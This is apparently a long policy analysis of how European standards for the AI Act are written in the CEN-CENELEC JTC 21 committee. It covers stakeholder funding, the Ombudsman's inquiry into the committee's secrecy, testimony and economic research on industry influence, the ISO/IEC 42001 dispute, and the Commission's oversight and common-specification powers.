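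Multinationals can join several national bodies through their offices in different countries, which is one way they turn resources into influence. ETUC, by contrast, told the officers it does not have the 34 experts it would need to put one in each voting national body.

### EU grants and the posts they support

EU law tries to correct some of this imbalance. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, gives four stakeholder organisations access to European committees, and the EU budget helps to pay for their work. The European Commission gave these average annual amounts, which cover all standardisation and not just AI:

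| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the Inclusiveness task group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
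| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the Inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

The four together receive about €4.2 million a year. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the regulation concluded that EU funding mostly offsets their costs of taking part. This is more plausible if it counts only the work they actually do, because an organisation that cannot afford to join a committee has no costs there. The same evaluation found that the length of projects and the cost of taking part still held the organisations back. ETUC's grant comes to about €100,000 per full-time standardisation post, and must also cover travel and outside experts.

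The EU also funds individual experts through its StandICT.eu programme, and separate EU grants have helped to recruit people from universities, societal organisations and small firms. Several civil society groups besides the four funded ones are also active in JTC 21, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

The four funded organisations can send experts to any working group and observers to any technical committee. They can read and comment on drafts but cannot vote. They can also file a formal opinion for or against a draft. National bodies see this opinion while the ballot is open, but it does not count in the result. ETUC told the officers at the CEN-CENELEC event that it rarely used this right, which it described as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

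Their committee posts may give them more influence than their opinions do. SBS leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, the only AI Act standard with a presumption of conformity so far. The same group is responsible for the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment, so SBS, rather than a multinational, leads the work on some of the most important texts. But SBS represents businesses, some of which sell AI, and the interests of those businesses do not always match those of the people an AI system makes decisions about.

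SBS and ETUC also proposed the task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. It was meant to find ways to reach people who were not yet taking part, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter*. The group meets every month, and its active members include Commission officials and a few industry representatives. Its newsletter began in January 2024 and had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. It gives outsiders the fullest regular account of the committee's projects. After the 2025 questionnaire, the group also proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive, but those proposals are behind the same login as the questionnaire's results.

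The legal basis for these grants may soon change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission's October proposal to speed up standard-setting would replace the 2012 regulation. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission says its plan would widen participation for smaller firms. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the position of all four organisations is open to negotiation.

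### The dispute over secrecy

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the committees. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients. It also asked for the minutes and working documents of JTC 21 and its working groups, and for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

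The complaint was partly about a code of conduct that CEN and CENELEC present at the start of each meeting. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted it as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the Commission later gave to the Ombudsman, applies only when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with the other person's consent. But participants seem to read it more broadly. One told the group that the confidentiality rules ruled out even discussing who was on the committee.

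Before complaining, the group also asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August 2025 that the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly, and neither held nor had access to documents showing the affiliations. The group did not ask the Commission to review that answer.

The answer on affiliations fits the European Commission's statement that the CEN-CENELEC platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert. The answer on minutes is harder to accept, because the Commission had said in January that minutes naming the participants went onto the platform after every meeting, and some of its officials have logins. That answer seems to depend on a distinction between holding a document and being able to open it on someone else's website.

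Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She also questioned the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice had said that the Commission monitored the standards bodies' work in detail.

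Much of the argument depended on *Public.Resource.Org*, the March 2024 judgment in favour of disclosing harmonised standards. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of several of these standards, and it had refused. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects.

The European Commission argued in its reply that this covers only standards it has already cited in the Official Journal. A draft has no legal effects, and neither do the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. The Commission added that it must refuse access to this preparatory material because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the texts. By the same reasoning, the public gained a right of access to EN 18286 when the Commission cited it, but not to the record of how the committee arrived at it.

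Anjinho thought the judgment left the matter unsettled. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

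The Commission also refused to apply its expert-group rules to the committees. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and deprive the committees of their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a company's engineer could disclose an employer and stay on the committee. The commercial argument is also weak here. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so a free draft might reduce their sales, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would. The Commission had also cited data protection earlier, but some national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

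The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the content of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions.

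The European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later under a headline that mentioned only the request for more transparency, so readers could easily take it as a finding against the Commission. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission regards the rules of CEN and CENELEC as those organisations' internal affair. Unless the two organisations choose to publish their experts' affiliations, the most likely way to make them public is for Parliament and the Council to require it in the new standardisation regulation.

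## Does industry's weight change what standards say?

Counting the company staff on a committee doesn't show whether industry has influence, in the sense that a standard ends up different from what it would have been without them. Companies could hold most of the seats on an AI committee and change nothing, because the other members would have written the same text anyway, or they could hold few seats and write nearly all of it.

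Engineers have volunteered to write industrial standards since around 1900, and the argument over industry's influence is about as old. According to Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, early critics feared that engineers employed by interested firms would serve their employers. Defenders answered that only engineers of the highest ability and integrity would join the committees, and that they would work for the common good.

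Most of the direct evidence about AI standards is testimony. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, several of them anonymously, about how large companies get the outcomes they want. Outsiders cannot check these accounts against drafts or minutes, and the group was already a critic of corporate lobbying. But some of the accounts are specific, and more than one person described the same practices.

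### How a company could shape a text

Participants who bring the first draft have an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the group that work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on testing for bias can submit it, and the closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A trade union without such a policy can only comment on the company's. This breaks no rule, and a working group short of time may welcome the text.

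The starting text can also come from the international committees. Corporate Europe Observatory cites figures from December 2023 showing that 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from ISO and IEC. In autumn 2024, JTC 21 rated more than a third of its projects as highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC work. Company employees who edit a text in SC 42 may therefore also be writing much of the European draft.

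Once there is a draft, a company benefits from having staff in several national delegations. Shrishak described how a multinational could send its best people to the German and French national bodies and have others repeat the same points elsewhere, so that the matter was settled before it reached the European level. An experienced expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company.

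This could work because a convenor has to judge how widely the group shares a view. In JTC 21 meetings, according to the same investigation, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so seven employees of one company, each from a different country, could look like broad agreement.

A company with no office in a country could pay a consultant to join the national body there. Some interviewees suggested this happens, and one spoke of companies trying to "stuff it with allies". I give this less weight than the line-manager story because the published account names no consultant who took a client's position. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on JTC 21, but that doesn't show that clients are paying for their views.

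A company can also outlast its opponents. Opposition counts only if objectors keep it up in minuted meetings, so people who cannot keep attending may lose an argument they were winning. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that combining her members' feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. Some of the people on the other side have twenty years' experience of the procedure. One JTC 21 expert described subtler skills, such as abstaining in a way that prompts everyone else to object, or asking for clarification at the right moment.

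Finally, companies may prefer requirements about process to measurable limits. A standard could require a provider to look for bias in its training data and take steps to reduce it, or it could set a maximum difference between the error rates for men and women. Shrishak worries that under a process requirement, a company can complete every step and still sell a system that does harm. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said that many stakeholders preferred best practice to enforceable requirements, and that a focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that the international texts contain many provisions that are only recommendations, and blamed industry lobbying for this because "requirements cost industry a lot of money."

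Missing limits may also have an innocent explanation. An error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts job applications might be far too high in a medical device, and a standard for every high-risk system has to cover both. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the European standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Its source is a Commission research brief from October 2024, when the standard was still in development, so the final text may differ. Even if the final text has no threshold, that alone won't show whether companies resisted one or nobody could find a number that made sense.

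The European Commission pushes in the other direction when it assesses finished standards. Its checklist includes reproducible tests, and requirements on the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. When its officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of their main concerns was how detailed the technical requirements were.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

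The best-documented AI case concerns quality management. According to the expert who worked in both committees, American participants and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard in SC 42 and also edited the European project.

Other experts objected that the international standard was written for organisations, while the Act regulates products, and that it defined risk differently. The same expert thought the ISO definition would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own opportunities and profit. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and follow the international standard only where it fitted. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

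The companies did not get what they reportedly wanted, because the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Some interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof, and a difficult disagreement can take a year to resolve even when nobody is trying to delay it.

The episode still supports part of the testimony about first drafts, because experts who wanted something different had to argue for changes to an existing text line by line. The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21, where the standard had to fit a law and the Commission had to approve it. If that is right, industry's preferences may have most effect where no outside authority has to accept the result. But this is one case, and much of the account of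 what happened inside the committees comes from one anonymous person. Hallensleben and the Commission confirmed the mismatch with the Act on the record, but not the lobbying.

### Who wins in other committees?

Research on older committees gives some support to the idea that resources matter. In *Technological choice in voluntary standards committees*, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu (1990) studied how committees chose between competing technologies. They compared the groups of firms behind the winning and losing options on factors including the firms' size, their market power, the number of written contributions they made and how good they believed their technology was.

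Technologies tended to win if larger firms supported them and if those firms submitted more written contributions in support. Market power helped buyers but not sellers. Sponsors' belief that their technology was superior did not predict whether it won. Sponsors are poor judges of their own proposals, and the losers may have been just as proud of theirs, so this doesn't mean that bad technology won. The finding on written contributions fits what Shrishak said about first drafts, although firms may also write more when they already expect to win.

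To find out who prevails in ISO and IEC, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe for *The New Global Rulers* (2011), asking how they learned of new international projects and how well they influenced them. European firms generally did better. Büthe and Mattli argue that a firm needs early information and a national system that can carry its views to the international committee, as well as expertise and economic power. European countries usually have one central standards body, which matches the way ISO and IEC are organised. American standardisation is split among many competing organisations, so American firms more often heard of a project late, when changing it was harder.

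That can be reconciled with the claim that American technology companies dominate SC 42, because a multinational with offices across Europe can join the European bodies too and avoid the handicap of its home system. But the survey is older than SC 42 and relied on firms' own reports of their influence. It also compared firms with other firms, so it is little help in judging whether companies as a group prevail over consumers or workers.

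### Eight more months at the IETF

Timothy Simcoe had better data, because the IETF keeps its drafts and mailing lists public. In the early 1990s the IETF was a fairly small community with many academics. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), Simcoe examined 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 to see how this shift affected the speed of agreement.

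A simple comparison over time would have been misleading, since the technology was also becoming more complicated. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that IETF working groups publish only as information or experiments, after the same review. A slow chair or a difficult subject should delay both, but companies have much less reason to fight over the informational and experimental documents, because the IETF does not endorse them.

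Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of addresses on each working group's mailing list that belonged to commercial domains, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change in the comparison group. The ratio rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies an added 234 days (30 × 7.8), a large effect given that published standards took 774 days on average.

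The estimate ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days in other versions of the analysis. The highest figure came from a check on one weakness in the design, which was that authors might give up on a controversial standard and publish it as information instead. Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "should" in each document's first version to predict which kind of document its authors had intended. The effect was larger for standards close to users' applications, where companies were developing new products, than for standards covering the older systems that route data.

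Drafts with an academic or non-profit author faced a further delay of about five months in the main analysis. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, but a university researcher who works on a single draft cannot. The finding would be discouraging for a researcher who wants to propose a safety test, but it is less secure than the main one. The delay fell to about three months, and was no longer statistically significant, when Simcoe compared only drafts from the same working group.

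None of this shows that companies made the standards worse. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that other documents cited standards more often when those standards took longer to finish. This might mean that the extra argument improved them, or just that people argue longer about important standards. The delay does suggest that companies were opposing one another, because having more of them in the group should not have slowed it down so much if they had all wanted the same text.

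JTC 21 is also late and has many companies with money at stake, but we can't assume that Simcoe's result explains its delay. The committee's secretariat blamed complexity and inexperienced drafters, and without a comparison group we can't separate those causes from commercial conflict.

### Consensus as a waiting contest

Why would a committee of rivals reach a good decision at all? Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat consensus as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. (Economics journals published the final versions of this paper and the IETF study in 2012.)

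In their model, two firms each propose a standard. Each knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. Either standard would be better than none, and neither firm earns anything until one concedes. If the firms cannot pay each other off or combine their proposals, each can only hold out or concede.

A firm with a poor proposal gives up first because it would gain little from winning with a weak standard and might do better with a share of the rival's stronger one. A firm with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it waits longer and the better proposal wins, even though nobody on the committee has compared the two.

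The length of the wait depends on how much more a winner earns than a loser. If the winner gets a share *W* of the standard's value and the loser a share *L*, the firms' vested interest is *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. If the quality of proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and firms discount the future at a rate *r* of 10% a year, then in Farrell and Simcoe's solution a firm with a proposal of quality *q* concedes after −(*v*/*r*) × ln(1 − *q*²) years.

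Take two proposals of quality 0.5 and 0.8:

| | Weaker vested interest | Stronger vested interest |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's and loser's shares | 60% and 40% | 75% and 25% |
| *v* | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wait until the weaker proposal's sponsor concedes | 1.4 years | 5.8 years |
| Value of the chosen standard, allowing for the delay | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Average value of an immediate coin toss | 0.65 | 0.65 |

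The better proposal wins in both columns, but the wait is four times as long in the second, where the vested interest is stronger. The firms do better by waiting than by tossing a coin on the first day when the vested interest is weaker, but worse when it is stronger. The same is true on average over all possible pairs of proposals, where waiting yields 0.59 with the weaker vested interest and 0.46 with the stronger one, compared with 0.50 for the coin toss.

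Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral participant can improve on the contest without knowing which proposal is better. The participant lets the firms wait for a while, so that the worst proposals drop out, and then picks one of the two at random. With the numbers above, the best time to pick is after about 17 months if vested interests are weaker and about 10 months if they are stronger. Real committees are unlikely to choose at random, but a few neutral members whose votes can break a deadlock could have a similar effect.

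The model gives a more favourable picture of industry's influence than the testimony does, largely because of what it leaves out. In the model, only the quality of a proposal makes a firm willing to wait. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms often need a standard sooner than large ones do, so a real contest may favour the large firm's proposal even when it is worse. They also expect that the firms that attend will be those with the strongest vested interests, while the eventual users will mostly stay away.

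For safety requirements, leaving out absent users matters more than the delay, because waiting can only help select among the proposals that somebody makes. If every company taking part proposes a standard with no limit on error rates, the winning standard will have no limit, even if it is the best one proposed.

### What companies bring to the committee

The usual defence of industry's role is that companies know things the committee needs. An engineer who has built a recruitment system knows which events it can log, how long a test takes and what breaks when the data change. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires highly technical people and industry expertise, and gave the same reason for rejecting a conflict-of-interest rule. It also pointed out that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards.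 They can meet the law in other ways, so they might ignore a standard they could not apply.

This is a strong argument for having companies on the committee, but a weaker one for letting them outnumber everyone else. Companies are well placed to say what a test would cost or whether anyone can run it, but they have no special authority on how much risk to job applicants is acceptable. The AI Act leaves some of those judgements about risk to the same committees.

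Another reply is that competitors check one another's proposals. At the IETF, Microsoft and AOL brought rival proposals for instant messaging to the same working group, and Cisco clashed with two start-ups over wireless networks. Each had good reason to find flaws in the other's design. JTC 21 has similar divisions. Its companies come from many industries, and most of its identified corporate experts work for European firms. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to the international ones, while Shrishak doubted that this helps small firms much, since they often sell in only one market.

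Rivalry is a less reliable check on how strict a standard is, because rival companies may both want cheaper tests. But industry may not be united on this either. A company that already runs expensive tests might want its competitors to have to pay for them too, and inspection firms such as DEKRA, which has two people on the committee by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, earn money from assessments. The few civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, so they have some influence despite being outnumbered.

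Nobody seems to have tested the claim directly for AI. A researcher could record the employer of everyone who commented on a draft, then check which comments changed the next version and whether they made the requirements stricter or looser. ISO committees have to record how they dealt with each comment, so much of the data for SC 42 should already exist. For JTC 21, the obstacle is a CEN-CENELEC rule that working documents should not be shared outside the bodies involved in the work.

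## How do governments steer committees they do not run?

The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21, yet it helped settle the committee's argument over ISO/IEC 42001 by ruling that the international standard did not fit the AI Act. It has this influence because it requests the standards for the Act and decides whether the finished standards get any legal effect. American and Chinese officials have no such power over SC 42.

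*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) compares how the EU uses its position in its dealings with CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO/IEC. The study draws on more than fifty documents and ten interviews held between October 2024 and March 2025. The interviewees spoke off the record, so other researchers cannot check what they said.

Hennessy and Mügge argue that the EU's influence over a standards body depends on where that body gets its authority. EU law gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI the exclusive right to write harmonised standards, which lawmakers could revoke. ISO and IEC would lose some prestige if EU law stopped recognising them, but they would go on writing standards. The EU can therefore use "hard" control, such as legal conditions, on the European bodies, but has to rely mostly on "soft" control, such as persuasion, with the international ones.

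Soft control is harder to demonstrate. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of the phrase "trustworthy AI". An EU expert group promoted it in 2019, and it then appeared in other countries' strategies and in ISO's work. But SC 42 had already set up a group on trustworthiness in 2018, so it may not have needed the EU's encouragement.

### The request, and why ETSI did not get one

The Commission has the most influence over a standard before anyone starts drafting it. It prepares its request with the standards bodies, the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and experts from member states. Two policymakers told Hennessy and Mügge that these parties negotiate a good deal before the Commission issues the request. In its request for AI standards, the Commission added strong language on inclusiveness and on expertise in fundamental rights. It also required a progress report every six months covering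 how small firms and societal groups are taking part.

The Commission also chooses who receives the request. ETSI has written many standards for EU law, but companies join it directly, and the largest pay more and have more votes. In February 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had "acquired more votes" there than the bodies that represent all the interested parties. It threatened to revise the law if the European organisations did not change how they made decisions. By the end of the year, Parliament and the Council had amended Regulation 1025/2012 so that only national standards bodies can decide on standards the Commission requests.

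The Commission then sent its AI request only to CEN and CENELEC. ETSI changed its rules to satisfy the Commission. As of November 2025, ETSI had 56 AI standards published or in progress, but Hennessy and Mügge knew of no ETSI standard among those meant to support the AI Act.

The change mainly stops companies from voting in their own name, and it may not have reduced their influence much. A multinational that loses its votes in ETSI can still join several national bodies, and industry holds most of the seats on the three national AI committees whose membership Corporate Europe Observatory examined.

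Governments may also use funding to steer committees. The EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association help fund all three European organisations. Their contribution to ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the cut. It looks like a punishment, but it may instead reflect a new funding agreement that ETSI signed in 2021.

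### Officials in the room

Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request, the European Commission formally has no say in the technical content, but it does send observers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven officials have the status of "European Counsellor" in JTC 21, and five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The counsellors attend plenary and working group meetings, explain what the law requires and review drafts.

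Commission officials attend the meetings to point out problems while the experts can still fix them. In the past, outside consultants assessed most harmonised standards, and problems often emerged only when a finished standard failed its assessment.

Accounts differ on how far the officials go. Two JTC 21 members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened in working groups of both JTC 21 and SC 42 when drafts departed from the Act. Hennessy and Mügge thought this was too little evidence to count intervention as an observed tactic, but in their conclusion they write that the EU has, by its own admission, actively taken part in the discussions. The admission they quote is only that officials follow discussions and monitor the work "much more than usual".

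Advice from Commission officials is hard to ignore, because their colleagues will assess whether the finished standard satisfies the law. One Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that knowledge and substance win arguments and that political pressure doesn't work. That may be true, but the Commission's role in the assessment still gives its officials an advantage in arguments about what the law means.

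It is also unclear how far the Commission was behind the October 2025 measures, when CEN and CENELEC asked a small group to finish six late drafts. Hennessy and Mügge say that if the Commission pressed for this, it went well beyond its role. The Commission has since said that it "urged CEN and CENELEC to take action" on the delays, which confirms that it applied pressure but doesn't show whose idea the small group was.

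### The checklist and the February 2025 review

For the AI standards, the Commission decided to use its own staff instead of the consultants, but kept the consultants' checklist, which it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The table gives some of the criteria, each with an invented clause that would probably fail it.

| Criterion | A clause that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| The requirements are coherent with EU law | "Risk means the effect of uncertainty on the provider's objectives" |
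| The standard does not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably | "Article 15 of the Act applies only to systems sold to the public" |
| The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices | "The provider shall carry out suitable robustness tests" |
| Tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that they show compliance in an objectively verifiable way | "The provider's experts shall judge whether the outputs are acceptable" |
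| Requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources | "Testers shall have five years' experience" |

A standard that met all of these criteria would be much stricter than the process requirements that critics of industry expect. But the Commission cannot apply the last criterion literally to every standard. It cited EN 18286 even though that standard is largely about how a provider organises its work. The citation was reasonable, since Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, but it means officials have to judge when the criterion applies.

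The Commission first tried the checklist on the AI standards in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. About a dozen officials from three units and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviewed all the drafts. The main problems they found were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards related to one another, and the standards' structure and scope.

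The Commission didn't say whether the requirements were too detailed or not detailed enough, but the checklist's demand for clear wording suggests they weren't detailed enough. The second problem matters because a provider has to use several of the standards together. For example, if the robustness standard requires testing in proportion to the risk, the risk management standard needs a method for determining that risk.

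The review warned the committee early, but it also shows the limits of the Commission's influence. Officials had attended meetings since JTC 21 began in 2021, yet the drafts still had basic problems when they should have been nearly finished.

### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission also assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, which would have let thousands of companies use an existing international standard. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the two management systems.

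Suppose a company sells software for screening job applicants, and the software wrongly rejects older people. Under ISO's definition of risk, which centres on the organisation's own objectives, the company might list lawsuits and lost customers as risks, calculate that they would cost less than retraining the model, and accept them. Under the AI Act, the risk is the harm to the applicants, which the company's savings do not reduce.

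ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. A company that follows the standard therefore has to consider rejected applicants, but it has considerable freedom to decide how much their interests should count.

The difference in objectives is harder to fix. ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI and wants to manage it responsibly while pursuing its own goals. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, and it can leave out controls from the standard's list if it justifies doing so. The management system in Article 17 is meant to ensure that a particular kind of product complies with the Act. It must include procedures for testing the product before, during and after development, monitoring it once it is on the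 market, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without having all of these procedures for the product it wants to sell.

Hennessy and Mügge treat the two problems as separate cases of international standards that did not fit the Act, but both concern the same document. They also report work to amend the international standard. This probably refers to JTC 21's own adaptation, which became EN 18286, so it isn't evidence that the Commission changed the international standard itself.

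### The power to refuse

The Commission's strongest power is deciding whether to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal. Without that citation, the standard gives no presumption of conformity. After citation, Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

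The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the right procedure and matches the law. This limit is not always clear, because technical content can determine whether a standard matches the law. For example, an accuracy standard without a minimum score might not deliver the "appropriate" accuracy that the Act requires.

Refusal also carries a political risk for the Commission. The main duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 whether or not there are standards. If the Commission rejects a late draft, companies will have to comply without a standard, and many will blame the Commission. JTC 21's members know this, so the threat of refusal may become less credible as the date approaches.

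### Should the Commission write the contested standards itself?

The AI Act lets the Commission fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows them if the standards bodies decline a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or do too little to address fundamental rights. It also requires that no cited standard covers the same requirements and that none is expected within a reasonable time.

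| | Harmonised standard | Common specification |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts in JTC 21 | The Commission |
| Who approves it | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The Commission, after member states' representatives vote |
| Who can comment | Anyone, through a national body's public enquiry | The Act's Advisory Forum, which the Commission must consult, and usually the public |
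| Effect for a provider that follows it | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| What other providers must do | Show that they meet the law in another way | Justify that their solution is at least equivalent |

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use common specifications much more widely. Their "twin track" proposal appears in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would keep the work that suits them, making products work together and setting minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take over where the interests of the people affected conflict directly with the provider's, or where protecting those people is politically controversial.

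Yeung and Shaw argue that the present process lacks public scrutiny and lets well-resourced companies weaken protections for everyone else. They cite the standards for high-risk AI as an example. On this view, it is a political question how much more often a recruitment system may reject qualified women than qualified men. When it became clear that JTC 21 would miss its August 2025 deadline, Yeung saw an opportunity for the Commission to step in.

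The proposal depends on the Commission running a more open process than the standards bodies do, which the Act does not guarantee. The Act requires the Commission to consult the Advisory Forum, where CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are permanent members, so the organisations whose work a specification would replace would be consulted on it. Yeung and Shaw accept that somebody still has to work out the procedures and the test for deciding which track a standard belongs on.

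The standards bodies and much of industry oppose common specifications. *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) warns that they could be less transparent, and might not work in practice because fewer independent experts would contribute. It says they should be used only in exceptional cases. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, published by the Spanish standards body UNE, describes the adoption process as unclear and warns against creating a parallel system. BusinessEurope (2026), the employers' federation, cautions against assuming that an alternative method will be quicker or better.

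The complaint about transparency is hard to take seriously from organisations that keep their working documents and their experts' affiliations private. They also have a commercial interest in objecting, because their members sell standards and the Commission would publish its specifications for free. But the practical objection has some merit. The AI Office would need people who know how to test products as different as medical devices and recruitment software, and about a dozen officials were only enough to review the drafts.

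*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, points out another difficulty, copyright, which remains unresolved. If the Commission borrowed text from an international standard, it would be giving away something that ISO sells, but a completely new text might conflict with the rules companies follow elsewhere.

The Commission has already written specifications with firm thresholds in another field. Since 2022, its common specifications for certain high-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV, have set how many samples a manufacturer must test and how accurate the results must be. Such thresholds are easier to set for HIV tests than for AI systems, though, because laboratories can usually establish whether a blood sample contains the virus, while people disagree about what counts as a fair decision on a job application.

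For AI, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications "at this stage", though it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards. It would reconsider if JTC 21 delivered standards that failed the assessment. The missed deadline already meets one of the Act's conditions for adopting common specifications, so the Commission is choosing to hold back. The postponement of the high-risk rules has since given it more time.

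### A new standardisation law and a rights adviser

The Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 would keep common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also let other standards organisations help with urgent or highly specialised work, reducing the control CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have over the system. BusinessEurope had earlier opposed recognising more European standards organisations or putting standardisation requests out to tender.

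Slow standard-setting is a large part of the motive for the proposal. A briefing by EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that delays in writing standards are fifth on the EU's list of the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market. The proposal would also create public repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law, and put new transparency duties on the standards bodies. Adach lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence among the proposal's other features.

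Reactions so far concern who would have a say. On 3 December, Small Business Standards and two other groups published the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). They welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation of small firms. In *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation had already asked for the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking standards against EU law and fundamental rights, and to replace the consultants with a permanent multidisciplinary team. The in-house AI review was a step towards such a team.

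In January 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC signed an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), under which FRA contributes its research and expertise to JTC 21. The agreement runs for three years, with a review every year, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026).

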